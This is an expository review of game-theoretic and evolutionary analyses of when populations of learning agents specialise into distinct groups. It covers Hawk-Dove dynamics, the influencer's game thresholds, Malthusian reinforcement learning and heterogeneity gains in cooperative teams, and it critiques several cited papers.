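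The same explanation fits Hawk-Dove. With f = −1, the payoff difference for a learner whose partner plays Hawk with probability q is 1 − 2q. This averages to zero when half of all actions are Hawk, but it can be anywhere from −1 to +1 in a single meeting. Meeting a pure Hawk moves a learner at p = 0.5 to about 0.38 in one step, but moves a learner at 0.01 only to 0.0098. Learners move in and out of the middle in large steps but rarely leave the regions near 0 and 1, so they accumulate there.

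This also explains the contrast with self-play. If all 200,000 learners started with identical policies, they would all face identical partners and take the same step, so the population would follow the self-play path to the mixture. The noise comes from the spread of starting policies, and it grows as learners move apart and their partners become more varied.

Opponent awareness changes the outcome because it adds a nonlinear term to the payoff. Because Rock-Paper-Scissors is zero-sum, this term is a penalty that grows with the square of how much the partner can change the learner's payoff by adjusting its own policy. The penalty is zero only for a learner that plays all three actions equally, so specialising is penalised and the groups never form.

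In Hawk-Dove with f = −2, the extra term is 2q²(1 − q)²(9p² − 1), where p is the learner's probability of playing Hawk and q is its partner's. The term increases with p, which pushes learners towards Hawk, and it curves upwards, which favours extreme strategies. In self-play it balances the ordinary payoff at p = 0.70, matching the 70 per cent that Bouteiller and colleagues report. The factor q²(1 − q)² is close to zero when the partner's strategy is nearly pure, so once most of the population plays nearly pure strategies, the bias towards Hawk fades and the population average can return to the equilibrium.

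### Whether payoffs maintain the groups

The two groups in the large Hawk-Dove population persist, but payoffs restore only the overall share of Hawk, as under the copying rule, and not the groups themselves. If someone resets a learner from p = 0.99 to p = 0.9, nothing pulls it back on average, so its p will wander again and may end up near either 0 or 1. When the overall share moves, learners with intermediate values of p do most of the adjusting, because those near 0 or 1 barely respond.

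In a small population, payoffs do favour specialising. The reason is that a learner never plays against itself. Suppose that n learners with separate weights all meet equally often, f = −1, and their average probability of Hawk is 1/2. A learner at 1/2 + d faces opponents whose average is slightly below 1/2, so for that learner Hawk pays better than Dove by

2d/(n − 1).

The advantage has the same sign as d, so learners on the Hawk side move further towards Hawk and those on the Dove side move further towards Dove. For d = 0.1, the advantage is 0.2 in a pair, about 0.02 among ten learners, and one millionth among 200,000, where it is far too small to matter. A fixed pair that splits into one Hawk and one Dove passes the return test, because if the Hawk plays Hawk slightly less often, it still faces a Dove and Hawk still has the higher payoff.

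A policy trained by self-play lacks this force altogether, because its opponent is a copy and changes with it.

In Rock-Paper-Scissors, the groups persist even though individual learners switch between them. Bouteiller and colleagues conclude that naive learning sustains diversity in this game, and the cycle does keep all three actions in use. But payoffs push learners towards whichever action beats the current majority, rather than returning a displaced learner to its old group.

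### When learning does follow the replicator equation

Some learning rules match the replicator equation exactly in a limit. The classic example comes from a 1997 theorem by the economists Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin, which Garrido-Merchán (2026) restates in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*. The learner stores its action probabilities directly. After it plays an action with probability p and earns a payoff u between 0 and 1, it raises that probability by αu(1 − p), where α is the step size, and shrinks the other probabilities in proportion.

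Averaging over the learner's own choices gives the replicator equation. With two actions, the learner plays the first with probability p and raises p by αu₁(1 − p). It plays the second with probability 1 − p and lowers p by αu₂p. The average change is

αp(1 − p)(u₁ − u₂),

which is α times the replicator rate. As α shrinks, the random variation around this average disappears, and the learner follows the equation over any fixed stretch of time.

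The theorem applies as the step size goes to zero with the number of learners fixed. Each learner is its own population, so the result can cover a split between learners. In Hawk-Dove with two learners near 1/2, the difference between their policies grows under these equations at a rate of half its current size per unit of time, until one plays Hawk and the other Dove. However, the theorem does not cover unlimited time, so it does not guarantee that a split lasts. With a fixed step size, a learner's small random errors can accumulate.

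Galstyan derives a replicator equation for agents that learn a value for each action and choose higher-valued actions more often, with a "temperature" T that sets how much they explore. The equation has an added term for randomness, or entropy, which he says has no direct analogue in population biology. This term pushes every learner away from pure strategies. Garrido-Merchán notes that the equation matches the learning process exactly only if the learner updates all its action values together, and approximately if it updates only the value of the action it took.

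The entropy term can undo a split. In Hawk-Dove, when a learner's p is a small distance d from 1/2, the entropy term pulls it back with a force of 4Td, while a force of 2d/(n − 1) pushes it to specialise. Learners therefore move apart only if T is below 1/(2(n − 1)), which is 0.5 for a pair and about 0.056 for ten learners. The same threshold applies to a policy gradient whose reward includes an entropy bonus of strength T.

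### When evolution follows a gradient

Conversely, mutation and selection can climb a fitness gradient. In the simplest case, one parent on a fixed fitness landscape has one slightly mutated offspring, with mutations equally likely in every direction. Selection keeps the fitter of the two somewhat more often. For a tiny mutation δ, the fitness difference is the size of the gradient g multiplied by the component of δ along g, so selection accepts uphill mutations more often than downhill ones. The sideways components cancel on average, so the average step points along g.

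In this model, evolution matches gradient ascent only in the average direction of its steps. Ordinary training estimates the gradient from a small sample of data, and the resulting noise can be correlated across weights. The model's random mutations produce no such correlations. The length of an evolutionary step also depends on the steepness of the landscape differently than it does in plain gradient descent with a fixed learning rate.

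The assumptions matter more for a population that might split. They require that fitness not depend on what others do, and that each mutation either take over or vanish before the next one arrives. A version with sexual mixing allows many mutations at once, but each must still eventually spread to everybody or die out. In a split, a variant persists without spreading to everybody, so these assumptions exclude splits.

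Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, proves a more general equivalence for a population that reproduces without mating. He follows a lineage whose trait values form a narrow bell curve with mean φ and variance σ². In the simplest version, one generation of selection moves the mean to

φ + σ² × (gradient of log fitness).

The variance acts as a learning rate, because selection can act only on existing differences. Mutation adds μ² to the variance each generation, so the curve would eventually become too wide for the approximation. Grimmer therefore repeatedly picks a random part of the lineage to follow, which reduces the variance by w² and adds random noise with variance w² to the mean. He shows that several standard training methods, including stochastic gradient descent, become faithful simulations of evolution once they include this noise. Adam, a widely used optimiser, also needs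 a change to its momentum term.

Grimmer assumes that fitness does not depend on how common a type is. This lets him divide a population into parts, let each evolve alone, and add the results together, weighted by their accumulated fitness. He calls the parts an "analytical bookkeeping device", so they are not evidence of groups in the population. Two lineages could sit on separate peaks of equal height, but nothing would restore the rarer one if it declined. Under frequency dependence, one part of the population changes the fitness of another, so adding the separate results no longer gives the correct result for the whole population.

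*Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents* (Jung, Asnacios and colleagues, 2026) models learning without a gradient. Its agents, which could represent simple microrobots, meet in pairs and compare rewards. The agent with the higher reward is more likely to pass its policy to the other, with probability ½(1 + tanh(α × reward difference)), where α sets how sharply this depends on the difference. Small random changes keep some variety in the population. Jung and colleagues derive an equation for the whole distribution of policies and connect it to the replicator equation and to the Moran model, a standard model of selection in a finite population.

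Jung and colleagues' equation for the whole distribution of policies could in principle describe two groups. But they assume that the policies follow a bell curve, which has only one peak, to obtain explicit solutions for the mean and variance. They also leave out physical interactions between agents, and each agent computes its reward from a memory of its own behaviour. A rare policy therefore gains nothing from being rare, so payoffs cannot maintain a second group.

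## Competition for shared resources

When agents share a limited resource, rare strategies have an advantage because fewer agents compete for the same part of it. In *Learning Dynamics of the Influencer's Game in Resource Landscapes*, Lovett and Fu (2026) study a game of this kind that is simple enough to determine exactly when gradient learners separate.

### The influencer's game

Each of N agents chooses a position on a line. A resource, such as customers, votes or food, lies along the same line, with an amount B(b) at each point b. An agent at position x has an influence at b that falls with distance:

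f(x, b) = exp(−(x − b)² / 2σ²)

Lovett and Fu call σ the agent's competitive reach. An agent with a long reach competes almost everywhere, and one with a short reach competes only near its own position. At every point, the agents divide the resource in proportion to their influence there, so agent i earns

uᵢ = Σ_b B(b) · f(xᵢ, b) / Σⱼ f(xⱼ, b).

The documentation of the accompanying software, InflGame (2025), gives the same payoff formula for a continuous resource, with an integral in place of the sum. If the resource totals 1, the agents' payoffs also total 1, wherever the agents are. All agents move at once, and each moves up the gradient of its own payoff.

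When all agents share a position, each gets 1/N of the resource. Their gradients are then zero only at x*, the average position of the resource. Whether the population splits depends on what happens to small differences between agents near x*.

### Moving together and moving apart

The Jacobian is a matrix that records how each agent's gradient responds to a small displacement of each agent. The agents are interchangeable at x*, so on a line this matrix contains only two different numbers. A is the effect of an agent's own displacement, and Δ is the effect of any one other agent's displacement. An agent displaced by e therefore moves at the speed

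A · e + Δ · (sum of the other agents' displacements).

If all agents are displaced by the same amount, that shared displacement grows or shrinks at the rate A⁺ = A + (N − 1)Δ. The gap between any two agents grows or shrinks at the rate A⁻ = A − Δ. Every small disturbance combines a shared displacement with gaps between agents, so these two rates determine whether the population stays together.

Let σ_B be the spread of the resource, measured as its standard deviation. For the bell-shaped influence above, Lovett and Fu's formulas become

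A⁺ = −(N − 1)/(N²σ²)

A⁻ = −(N − 1)/(N²σ²) · [1 − ((N − 2)/(N − 1)) · σ_B²/σ²].

The first rate is always negative, so a group that drifts away from x* together comes back. The second is positive, and gaps between agents grow, when

σ < √((N − 2)/(N − 1)) · σ_B.

With two agents the threshold is zero, so they return to the same position no matter how short their reach is. This matches the economist Harold Hotelling's result that two competing sellers on a street both end up in the middle. The threshold is 0.707 times the spread of the resource with three agents and 0.894 times with six.

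The number of agents matters because it changes how an agent's share responds to its influence. Suppose a move multiplies an agent's influence by 1.65 at one point and divides it by 1.65 at another. With one rival, the agent's share rises from 50 per cent to 62 at the first point and falls to 38 at the second, so the gain and the loss cancel. With two rivals, its share rises from 33 per cent to 45 at the first and falls to 23 at the second, a gain of 12 points for a loss of 10. Leaving the centre also has a drawback, because it takes the agent further from the resource on average. Two agents near x* face only this drawback, while three or more also have a net gain, which outweighs it once their reach is short enough for gaps to grow.

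### Separation when no single move pays

Lovett and Fu's threshold concerns agents that all move at once. Their matrices also imply a second threshold, which they do not report, for an agent that moves alone while the others stay at x*. Its payoff then curves upwards or downwards according to the sign of A. Combining the two rates gives A = [A⁺ + (N − 1)A⁻]/N, which works out as

A = −(N − 1)/(N²σ²) · [1 − ((N − 2)/N) · σ_B²/σ²].

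A small lone move therefore pays only when σ < √((N − 2)/N) · σ_B, which requires a shorter reach than separation does.

| Agents | Gaps grow below | A small lone move pays below |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | never | never |
| 3 | 0.707 σ_B | 0.577 σ_B |
| 6 | 0.894 σ_B | 0.816 σ_B |
| 1,000 | 0.9995 σ_B | 0.9990 σ_B |

Between the two thresholds, no agent gains by making a small move alone, yet gradient learners separate. For example, suppose half the resource is at −1 and half at +1, so that σ_B = 1, and three agents each have a reach of 0.65. If the other two are at 0, an agent that moves from 0 to 0.1 lowers its payoff from 33.33 to 33.28 per cent. But if one of the others is already at −0.1, the same move raises its payoff from 33.36 to 33.51 per cent.

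Here A is −0.11 and Δ is −0.21. A displaced agent is drawn back towards the centre, but it pushes each of the others the opposite way almost twice as strongly, so the gap between two agents grows at a rate of about 0.10 times its size. The specialising force in small Hawk-Dove populations has the same source, but A is zero there because a player's own payoff is linear.

Lovett and Fu state that the game has a symmetric Nash equilibrium at every reach. Their own matrices contradict this below the second threshold, where x* is a minimum of the lone agent's payoff and no other shared position has a zero gradient. Their theorem assumes that influence has a single peak, but this does not guarantee that payoff has one. The contradiction does not affect the separation threshold, which depends only on the gradients.

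### The link to evolutionary branching

As N grows, the two thresholds meet at σ = σ_B. This is also the evolutionary condition for rare variants to invade a population at x*. *Evolving life-history traits promote biodiversity via eco-evolutionary feedback mechanisms* (Chaparro-Pedraza and Bank, 2025) derives it for animals that eat two foods. The best trait values for the two foods are a distance D apart, and τ is the width of an animal's feeding range. At the midpoint, selection favours extreme types only if D/τ > 2. Two equal foods have a spread of D/2, so the feeding range must be narrower than the spread.

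Dieckmann and Doebeli's condition, σ_C < σ_K, looks different because σ_C measures competition between two birds, while σ measures one bird's reach across the seeds. If each bird feeds over a bell curve of width σ and the seeds follow a bell curve of width σ_B, then σ_C² = 2σ² and σ_K² = σ_B² + σ², so the condition again reduces to σ < σ_B.

In Chaparro-Pedraza and Bank's biological model, selection draws the population to the midpoint only if food is productive enough. Otherwise the population is small and competes weakly, so it specialises on one food and leaves the other largely unused. The influencer's game has no such requirement, because agents always divide up the whole resource, however far away they are, so a group at one end always has a reason to move back. In some tasks, rewards go uncollected when no agent is nearby, and a trained population may then settle at one end without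 splitting.

Evolution can also split a population when no single rare variant could start the split. Doebeli and Ispolatov (2010), in *Continuously stable strategies as evolutionary branching points*, replace the square in the two bell curves with a higher power, which flattens their tops. With a fourth power, and competition between 1 and 1.41 times as wide as the resource curve, any rare variant fails against residents at x*. But two types on either side of x* can coexist and diverge once chance has made them common enough. Gradient learners between the thresholds don't depend on chance in this way, because even the smallest gap between them grows.

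### Groups, cycles and starting positions

Lovett and Fu simulated three and six agents on a line from 0 to 1, with two equal peaks of resource. In their main example the peaks are at 0.25 and 0.75 and the spread is about 0.267. For three agents the threshold is then 0.189, and the outcome changes several times as reach falls below it:

- Just below 0.189, the agents take up three different positions between the peaks. These positions move apart gradually as reach falls.
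- At 0.158, small oscillations around the three positions stop dying out. The agents then chase one another around the line indefinitely.
- At a still shorter reach, two agents settle together near one peak and the third settles near the other.

The simulation started from 10,000 random points at each of four values of reach. At a reach of 0.25, every run ended with all agents together, and at 0.18 every run ended with them in three separate positions. At 0.125, 97 per cent of runs cycled, and at 0.05 every run ended with a pair and a single agent. An agent at the centre gains from a small move away on its own only when reach is below 0.154, yet the agents separated in all 10,000 runs at 0.18.

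The split between the pair and the single agent is lasting by all three tests. The difference persists, and if an agent is moved slightly, its own gradient returns it to its position. The paired agents stay together because they behave as they would in a two-agent game around their own peak, where the two never separate. The cycling agents also remain different from one another, but none keeps its position, so they do not form lasting groups.

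The return test holds because each agent can occupy only one position. If a policy could divide its time between the two peaks, its payoff would be linear in the share of time it spent at each, as in Hawk-Dove. Only the weak small-population force would then favour committing to one peak.

With six agents, the outcome depends on the starting positions. Across 20,000 starts at a reach of 0.18, 60 per cent of runs ended with three agents at each peak, and the rest with four at one and two at the other. At a reach of 0.10, only 40 per cent split evenly. If each agent had gone to the peak on its own side, 31 per cent of runs would have split evenly and 19 per cent would have ended with five agents at one peak and one at the other. The payoffs therefore evened out the most lopsided starts, but many runs still ended unevenly. When the peaks were further apart, at 0.1 and 0.9, 8 per cent of runs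 at a reach of 0.15 still ended in a five-to-one split.

Groups can split again as reach falls. In one sequence with the peaks at 0.1 and 0.9, six agents first divided into two groups of three, and at a reach of 0.054 each group divided into a pair and a single agent. The three-agent formula, applied to the spread of each peak (about 0.08), predicts this split at about 0.056. This close match supports Lovett and Fu's description of the groups as smaller influencer's games.

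They also built a landscape from real LinkedIn job postings, which a language model scored for relevance to technology and to finance. With two dimensions, the spread along the widest direction sets the threshold, and the theory predicts a threshold of 0.43 for 1,000 simulated job seekers. The job seekers formed one cluster at a reach of 0.45 and several at 0.24. These results agree with the theory but only place the threshold between 0.24 and 0.45. The job seekers' learning rule was also artificial, so the test doesn't show how real applicants behave.

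### Four agents at one peak, two at the other

In the uneven outcome for six agents, four are at one peak and two are at the other. Each peak supplies half of the total resource, so the four agents get 12.5 per cent each and the two get 25 per cent each. Gradient learners can stay in this state indefinitely.

When reach is short, one of the four agents would gain by jumping to the other peak, where it would share half the resource with two others and earn 16.7 per cent. Its gradient keeps it where it is because it would earn almost nothing halfway there. If it did jump, each peak would have three agents, all earning 16.7 per cent, and none would gain by jumping.

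If agents reproduced in proportion to payoff, the groups would tend to even out without any agent crossing the gap. Each member of the type that earns 25 per cent would leave twice as many copies as each member of the type that earns 12.5 per cent, and the higher-earning group would grow until half the population was at each peak. An evolutionary model may therefore correctly predict that a population of gradient learners will split but give the wrong group sizes.

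### When agents learn by trial and error

Lovett and Fu repeated the experiment with Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table of estimated values for its actions and updates it from the rewards it receives. Each agent saw only its own position on a grid of 11 points and could step left, stay or step right. It chose a random action 10 per cent of the time and otherwise favoured actions with higher estimated values.

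| | Theory | Gradient learners | Q-learners | Small lone move pays below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents | 0.189 | 0.188 | 0.169 | 0.154 |
| 6 agents | 0.239 | 0.238 | 0.226 | 0.218 |

The Q-learners separated at a slightly shorter reach than the theory predicts, but before a learner would have gained by moving alone. Lovett and Fu suggest that the coarse grid hides small advantages away from the centre. Random exploration may contribute too, since randomness also works against specialising in Hawk-Dove.

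The 100 trials at each reach provide less replication than 100 independent runs would, because the agents kept their value tables from one trial to the next. The 75 trials that Lovett and Fu averaged are therefore successive stages of the same agents' learning. Averaging also blurs the cycles that three agents still produced.

### When only the winner learns

*Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (Li, January 2026) makes the broader claim that competition alone is enough to make learners specialise. Li tested eight learners on six kinds of data, including cryptocurrency prices, weather and city traffic. Each kind of data had four or six regimes, such as rising or falling markets, and five prediction methods.

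In each round, every learner picks a method for the current regime, and the learner with the highest score wins. Only the winner updates, increasing its confidence in the method it used and its "affinity" for the current regime. Each learner has one affinity per regime, and its affinities add up to 1. An optional bonus of strength λ multiplies a learner's score in the regime where its affinity is highest.

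Li measures specialisation with an index:

SI = 1 − H(α)/log R,

where α is a learner's set of affinities, H is their entropy (a measure of how evenly they are spread), and R is the number of regimes. Equal affinities give 0, and affinity for a single regime gives 1. A learner with affinities of 0.82, 0.06, 0.06 and 0.06 scores about 0.52.

The average index was 0.747 with the bonus at λ = 0.3 and 0.329 without it, compared with 0.127 for learners that picked methods at random. By these figures, competition without the bonus accounts for only about a third of the rise above the random level, although Li concludes that competition causes specialisation and the bonus merely speeds it up. The bonus directly favours specialists because it rewards a learner for concentrating on the regime where it has already won most. Li argues that the bonus would achieve nothing without competition, but did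 not test it alone.

The result without the bonus also depends heavily on the update rule. When λ = 0, affinity only records wins and affects neither the choice of method nor the score. Every learner takes part in every regime and keeps separate beliefs for each, so getting better in one doesn't make it worse in another. Learners diverge because only the winner of each round learns from it, so an early winner becomes more likely to win the next round in that regime.

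Payoffs in this contest encourage learners to use the same methods. In Li's worked example, a method's score is a fixed value for the regime plus random noise. In a rising market, the best method averages 0.90 and the next best 0.85. If all eight learners use the best method, each wins one time in eight, and any learner that switches to another method wins less often. Identical learners that use the best method in every regime are therefore in equilibrium. Li's proof that identical learners cannot be in equilibrium assumes that learners can leave a crowded regime for an emptier one, but the algorithm doesn't let them choose their regime. If every learner could learn from its own scores, they should all find the same best methods.

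The index measures how concentrated each learner is, not how much learners differ, so it can't show whether a population has split. Eight learners with the same single favourite regime would average 1. Li acknowledges this problem for data with only one regime, where every learner's index is high but the population has no diversity.

Li also reports that three standard multi-agent algorithms averaged only 0.167, but their settings were not tuned for this task. Two of them, QMIX and independent Q-learning, have the same scores to three decimal places on all four datasets compared, which is hard to explain for two different algorithms. The specialised populations predicted 26.5 per cent better on average than populations restricted to a single method. This shows the value of changing methods between regimes, but a single learner could also do that. Li notes the lack of a comparison with a perfect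 switcher.

Agents have more reason to specialise when being good at one task makes them worse at another. *How intelligence can change the course of evolution* (Bennati, Aguilar and Helbing, 2017) simulated foragers that inherited an aptitude between 0 and 1, with each extreme suited to one of two foods. The season determined which food was available. Foragers that could not learn evolved into two specialist groups of similar size. Those that could adjust their skill during their lives evolved an intermediate aptitude, from which they could adapt to either food. Agents that can adapt quickly to every situation may therefore have little reason to specialise, even where agents that cannot learn would split into groups.

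### Populations whose sizes follow payoff

*Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* (Leibo, Wheelwright and colleagues, 2018) describes an early design in which payoffs change both what agents do and how many of them meet. The name refers to Thomas Malthus, who argued that populations grow when incomes rise. The agents are divided into "species", whose members share one network, and are placed on "islands", which are copies of one environment. After each episode, the program shifts each species towards the islands where its members earned more.

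Leibo and colleagues point out that this is migration, because each species keeps the same total number of members. A species that does well on one island gains members there only from its own populations on other islands, so a low-earning species cannot die out. The program adjusts each species' distribution over islands with a softmax policy gradient, plus an entropy term that keeps a few members on poorer islands.

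Leibo and colleagues tested specialisation with a foraging game in which two types of shrub suppress each other's growth. The longer an agent kept eating one type, the more it earned for each shrub, but its reward dropped back to 1 when it switched. Specialists in one type also helped specialists in the other by clearing away competing shrubs. The experiment compared one species of 960 agents with four species of 240 each, in both cases spread over 60 islands.

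The four species earned more reward than the single species, both in total and per agent. With separate networks, a species that begins with a slight preference for one shrub can specialise in it, which gives another species a reason to specialise in the other. A single network has to learn both roles and select one based on each agent's situation. The results cover rewards, population sizes and how often agents were penalised for switching, but not what each species ate, so they don't show directly whether the species specialised. Four networks also have four times as many weights as one, which may explain some of the difference in reward.

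In a second version, the common shrub gave a reward of at most 8 and the rare one up to 250, so specialists in the rare shrub were much better off. The four species still outperformed the single one. As with the six agents at two peaks, very unequal payoffs were not enough to even out the roles, although the species totals were fixed, so the roles could not have evened out through changes in the size of each species.

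Changing population sizes can also help gradient learners leave a poor strategy. In another game, agents were young clams that could settle at any time but then had to stay put for the rest of the episode. Settling gave an immediate reward, but richer feeding patches lay more than ten steps away. Agents trained alone always settled early, and a curiosity bonus did not reliably help. On crowded islands, clams whose shells touched earned nothing, so agents spread out and eventually found the patches. They still swam to the patches when tested alone. Agents trained in a fixed group of 32 also found the patches, but less consistently, and they later went back to settling early.

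## Teams that share a reward

The agents in a team all receive the same reward, whereas in the influencer's game, whatever one agent gains, the others lose. A team member therefore never benefits from a strategy just because it is rare. Team members may still develop different strategies if dividing the work would increase the team's reward, but training does not always produce that division of labour.

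### Identical agents and specialists

Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, work out when division of labour pays. In their model, each of N agents has one unit of effort to spread over M tasks. Two rules turn these efforts into a reward:

- An inner rule, T, turns the agents' efforts on one task into a score for that task.
- An outer rule, U, combines the task scores into the team's reward.

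The inner rule treats all agents alike, the outer rule treats all tasks alike, and extra effort never lowers the result. R_hom is the highest reward the team can earn if all agents divide their effort in the same way. R_het is the highest it can earn if each agent divides its effort as it likes. The difference is the heterogeneity gain:

ΔR = R_het − R_hom.

Suppose two agents each divide one unit of effort between two tasks. A task's score is the most effort any one agent puts into it, and the team's reward is the lower of the two scores. If both agents put c into the first task and 1 − c into the second, the team earns the smaller of c and 1 − c, which is at most 0.5. If each agent puts all its effort into a different task, the team earns 1. The heterogeneity gain is the difference between these best rewards, 0.5. With M tasks and at least as many agents, identical agents earn at most 1/M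 and specialists still earn 1.

The gain disappears if a task's score is the average effort the agents put into it. Each task then scores 0.5 whether both agents split their time equally between the tasks or each takes one task.

Sometimes an agent can't divide its effort between tasks and has to pick one. The table gives the gain for two agents and two tasks in both cases, and the gain Amir and colleagues measured after training.

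| Task's score | Team's reward | Divisible effort: predicted | Divisible effort: learned | One task each: predicted | One task each: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best contributor | Worst task | 0.5 | 0.504 | 1 | 1 |
| Best contributor | Average task | 0.5 | 0.496 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average contributor | Worst task | 0 | 0.000 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For the other six combinations of worst, average and best, the predicted gain is zero, and the learned gain was within 0.003 of that.

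In the last row, agents have a reason to specialise when they must pick one task, but not when they can divide their effort. Similarly, Hawk-Dove's payoffs maintain a split between policies only if a single policy cannot mix the two actions.

### How curvature determines the gain

The general results depend on how a rule's score changes when the same total effort becomes more concentrated. A rule is Schur-convex if moving effort from a smaller contributor to a larger one never lowers the score, and Schur-concave if such a move never raises it. The maximum is Schur-convex, the minimum is Schur-concave, and the average is both because it depends only on the total.

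Amir and colleagues prove three results for divisible effort:

- **Concave inner rule.** If every inner rule is Schur-concave, the heterogeneity gain is zero. Any division of labour can be replaced by identical agents that put the same total effort into each task, and no task's score falls.
- **Convex inner rule.** Suppose that every inner rule is strictly Schur-convex, so that concentrating effort always raises the score, and that the team's reward rises whenever any task's score does. The gain is then positive, unless the only way for identical agents to earn their maximum is for all of them to work on one task.
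- **Convex outer rule.** Suppose that the outer rule is strictly Schur-convex, that a task without effort scores zero, and that the task scores always add up to the same total. The gain is then zero, because the team does best when everyone works on one task.

The second result follows from reassigning effort among the agents. If identical agents spread their effort over several tasks, the team can have fewer agents work on each task while keeping the total effort on it the same. This lowers no task's score and raises at least one, so the reward rises.

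For example, let a task's score be the sum of the squares of the agents' efforts. One full-time agent contributes 1, while two half-time agents together contribute 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If the reward is the sum of the two task scores, specialists earn 2. Two agents that both work full-time on the same task also earn 2, so specializing brings no gain, which is the exception in the second result. If the reward is instead the sum of the square roots of the task scores, the team does better by covering both tasks, because specialists still earn 2 while identical agents earn at most 1.41.

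The third result also depends on the task scores having a constant total. For example, if a task's score is the effort of its best contributor and the reward is the sum of the squared task scores, identical agents earn at most 1 and specialists earn 2, even though this outer rule is strictly Schur-convex. The third result doesn't apply here because the task scores add up to 1 for identical agents and 2 for specialists.

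The worst-task reward in the opening example doesn't meet the conditions of the second result either, because raising the score on the better task leaves the reward unchanged. Amir and colleagues calculate the gains separately for different combinations of worst, average and best.

The model also applies to two established games. In a team version of Colonel Blotto, several colonels divide their troops among battlefields against a fixed opponent. Only the total number of troops on each battlefield counts, so the colonels gain nothing by using different plans. In level-based foraging, agents move around a grid and collect food. If one agent is enough to collect any item, identical agents all go to the same item and collect one at a time, while specialists can collect as many at once as there are agents or items, whichever is fewer. Specializing helps here because an agent, unlike a colonel,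 can't divide its effort among several places.

### What trained teams gained

Amir and colleagues measured the gain in practice by training two versions of each team with the same policy-gradient method. In one version each agent had its own network, and in the other all agents shared one. The gain is the difference between the two versions' rewards.

With four agents and four tasks, the predicted gain from a best-contributor rule is 0.75 for both the worst-task and the average-task reward. With divisible effort, the measured gains were 0.69 and 0.72, respectively. These match the prediction only approximately, although Amir and colleagues describe the match as exact.

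Teams with separate networks can also earn less than teams with a shared network. In one game, eight agents earned a reward only if they all chose the same task out of eight. Teams with separate networks earned 0.75 less on average than teams with a shared network, with a standard deviation of 0.5 over eight runs. Amir and colleagues attribute this to slower learning and report that longer training closes such gaps.

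They then tried the same rules in simulations where agents have to move. In one, two agents steer towards two goals, and an agent's effort on a goal depends on its distance from that goal. With a best-contributor rule and a worst-task reward, the gain was 0.21 (standard deviation 0.03 over nine runs). Agents with a shared network both moved towards the midpoint between the goals, while agents with separate networks each took a different goal. With an average-task reward the gain was 0.12, and for the other seven combinations it was at most 0.01.

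In a game of tag with two chasers and two escapers, the gains were positive for the three combinations in the table above, as predicted for agents that must pick one task each. But the gain for the average-task reward was unreliable, at 0.36 with a standard deviation of 1.44. In a football drill, one agent needed to deal with the ball and the other with an opponent. Amir and colleagues added their reward to the usual football reward, so the theory covered only part of the total reward. The gain was still 1.76 under the worst-task reward and 1.18 under the average-task reward. It was close to zero in two control conditions.

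They also had an algorithm adjust the two rules to maximize the measured gain. It made the inner rule convex and the outer rule concave, even when it started from the opposite arrangement.

In these experiments, separate learners often found a valuable division of labour. The results don't prove that learners will do so in general, and Amir and colleagues list that question as an open problem.

### A valuable split that training misses

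The heterogeneity gain compares the best possible teams. Gradient training changes policies in small steps, so even when the gain is positive, a split also depends on whether a series of small improvements leads to it.

*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of how training can miss a better split. Each of ten robots chooses action a, b or c. The team earns 1 if all ten choose a, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c. Every other combination earns nothing. The split earns the most, but robots that all choose a will keep doing so. If a few of them occasionally try b or c, the team usually earns nothing on those occasions. The robots would keep choosing a even if the split earned 100, because all ten would have to change at once to reach it.

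Once agents reach a split, the shared reward helps maintain it. All agents climb the same reward, so with exact gradients and small steps it never falls, and they can't chase one another in cycles the way three agents did in the influencer's game. If they settle at an isolated peak of the reward with different strategies, a small disturbance lowers the reward, and training restores the split by climbing back to the peak.

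### Why one agent cannot improve a symmetric team

Teams often consist of agents that start out identical or that training keeps identical. Emmons and colleagues prove that if all agents use the same strategy, and no small change made by all of them together would raise the reward, then the team is at a Nash equilibrium. This means that no agent can raise the reward by changing its strategy alone, even by a large change.

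The proof covers the case where one agent could help the team by switching to some action. If every agent shifts a small probability ε towards that action, the chance that exactly one agent's action changes is roughly proportional to ε, and the chance that two or more change is roughly proportional to ε². When ε is small enough, the benefit from single changes outweighs any harm from multiple ones. The shared shift would therefore raise the reward, which contradicts the starting assumption.

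The theorem also covers teams with several kinds of agent, as long as interchangeable agents use the same strategy. It holds approximately if the agents' rewards are nearly equal or if training stops close to a local optimum. But it requires that agents can shift a tiny amount of probability to any single action. A policy that draws its actions from a bell curve can't do this, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

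The theorem implies that retraining one agent while the others stay fixed can't improve a team that is at a symmetric optimum. A developer who wants to turn identical agents into specialists therefore has to change at least two of them to improve the team.

### Leaving the mixture

The simplest case is a game in which two agents each get a reward of 1 if they choose different actions and 0 if they choose the same one. Emmons and colleagues use a version with two taxis, where one should take passengers home and the other should take passengers to work. The rewards are 2 and 1 instead of 1 and 0, which doesn't affect the incentives.

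Let p and q be the probabilities that the two agents choose the first action. The expected reward is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq.

If both agents use the same probability p, the team's expected reward is 2p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/2. This pair of policies is an equilibrium, because when one agent uses p = 1/2, the expected reward is 1/2 whatever the other does.

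Now give the agents separate weights, and write p = 1/2 + u and q = 1/2 + v. The reward is then

1/2 − 2uv,

which is higher whenever u and v have opposite signs. If each agent adjusts its own probability along the gradient, u changes at the rate −2v and v at the rate −2u. By the Jacobian method used for the influencer's game, a displacement that both agents share shrinks at a rate of 2 times its size, while the gap between them grows at the same rate. With a step size of 0.1, agents that start at 0.51 and 0.49 reach 1 and 0 in 22 steps. Agents that start at exactly the same probability never separate, but random starting weights or noisy gradients normally provide a small difference.

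The first agent's gradient is 1 − 2q, the same as in a fixed pair playing Hawk-Dove with f = −1. The agents in both pairs therefore separate in the same way, and payoffs then maintain the difference, although the team's specialists earn equal rewards, unlike the Hawk and the Dove.

Emmons and colleagues prove a general version of this instability. If agents at a symmetric optimum choose their actions at random, some small joint change that moves their policies in different directions will raise the reward, but no small joint change will if they all choose a fixed action. The result doesn't apply to degenerate games, such as those in which the agents' random choices make no difference to the reward. It also doesn't guarantee a lasting split, because agents that move away from a random optimum may still end up all acting alike.

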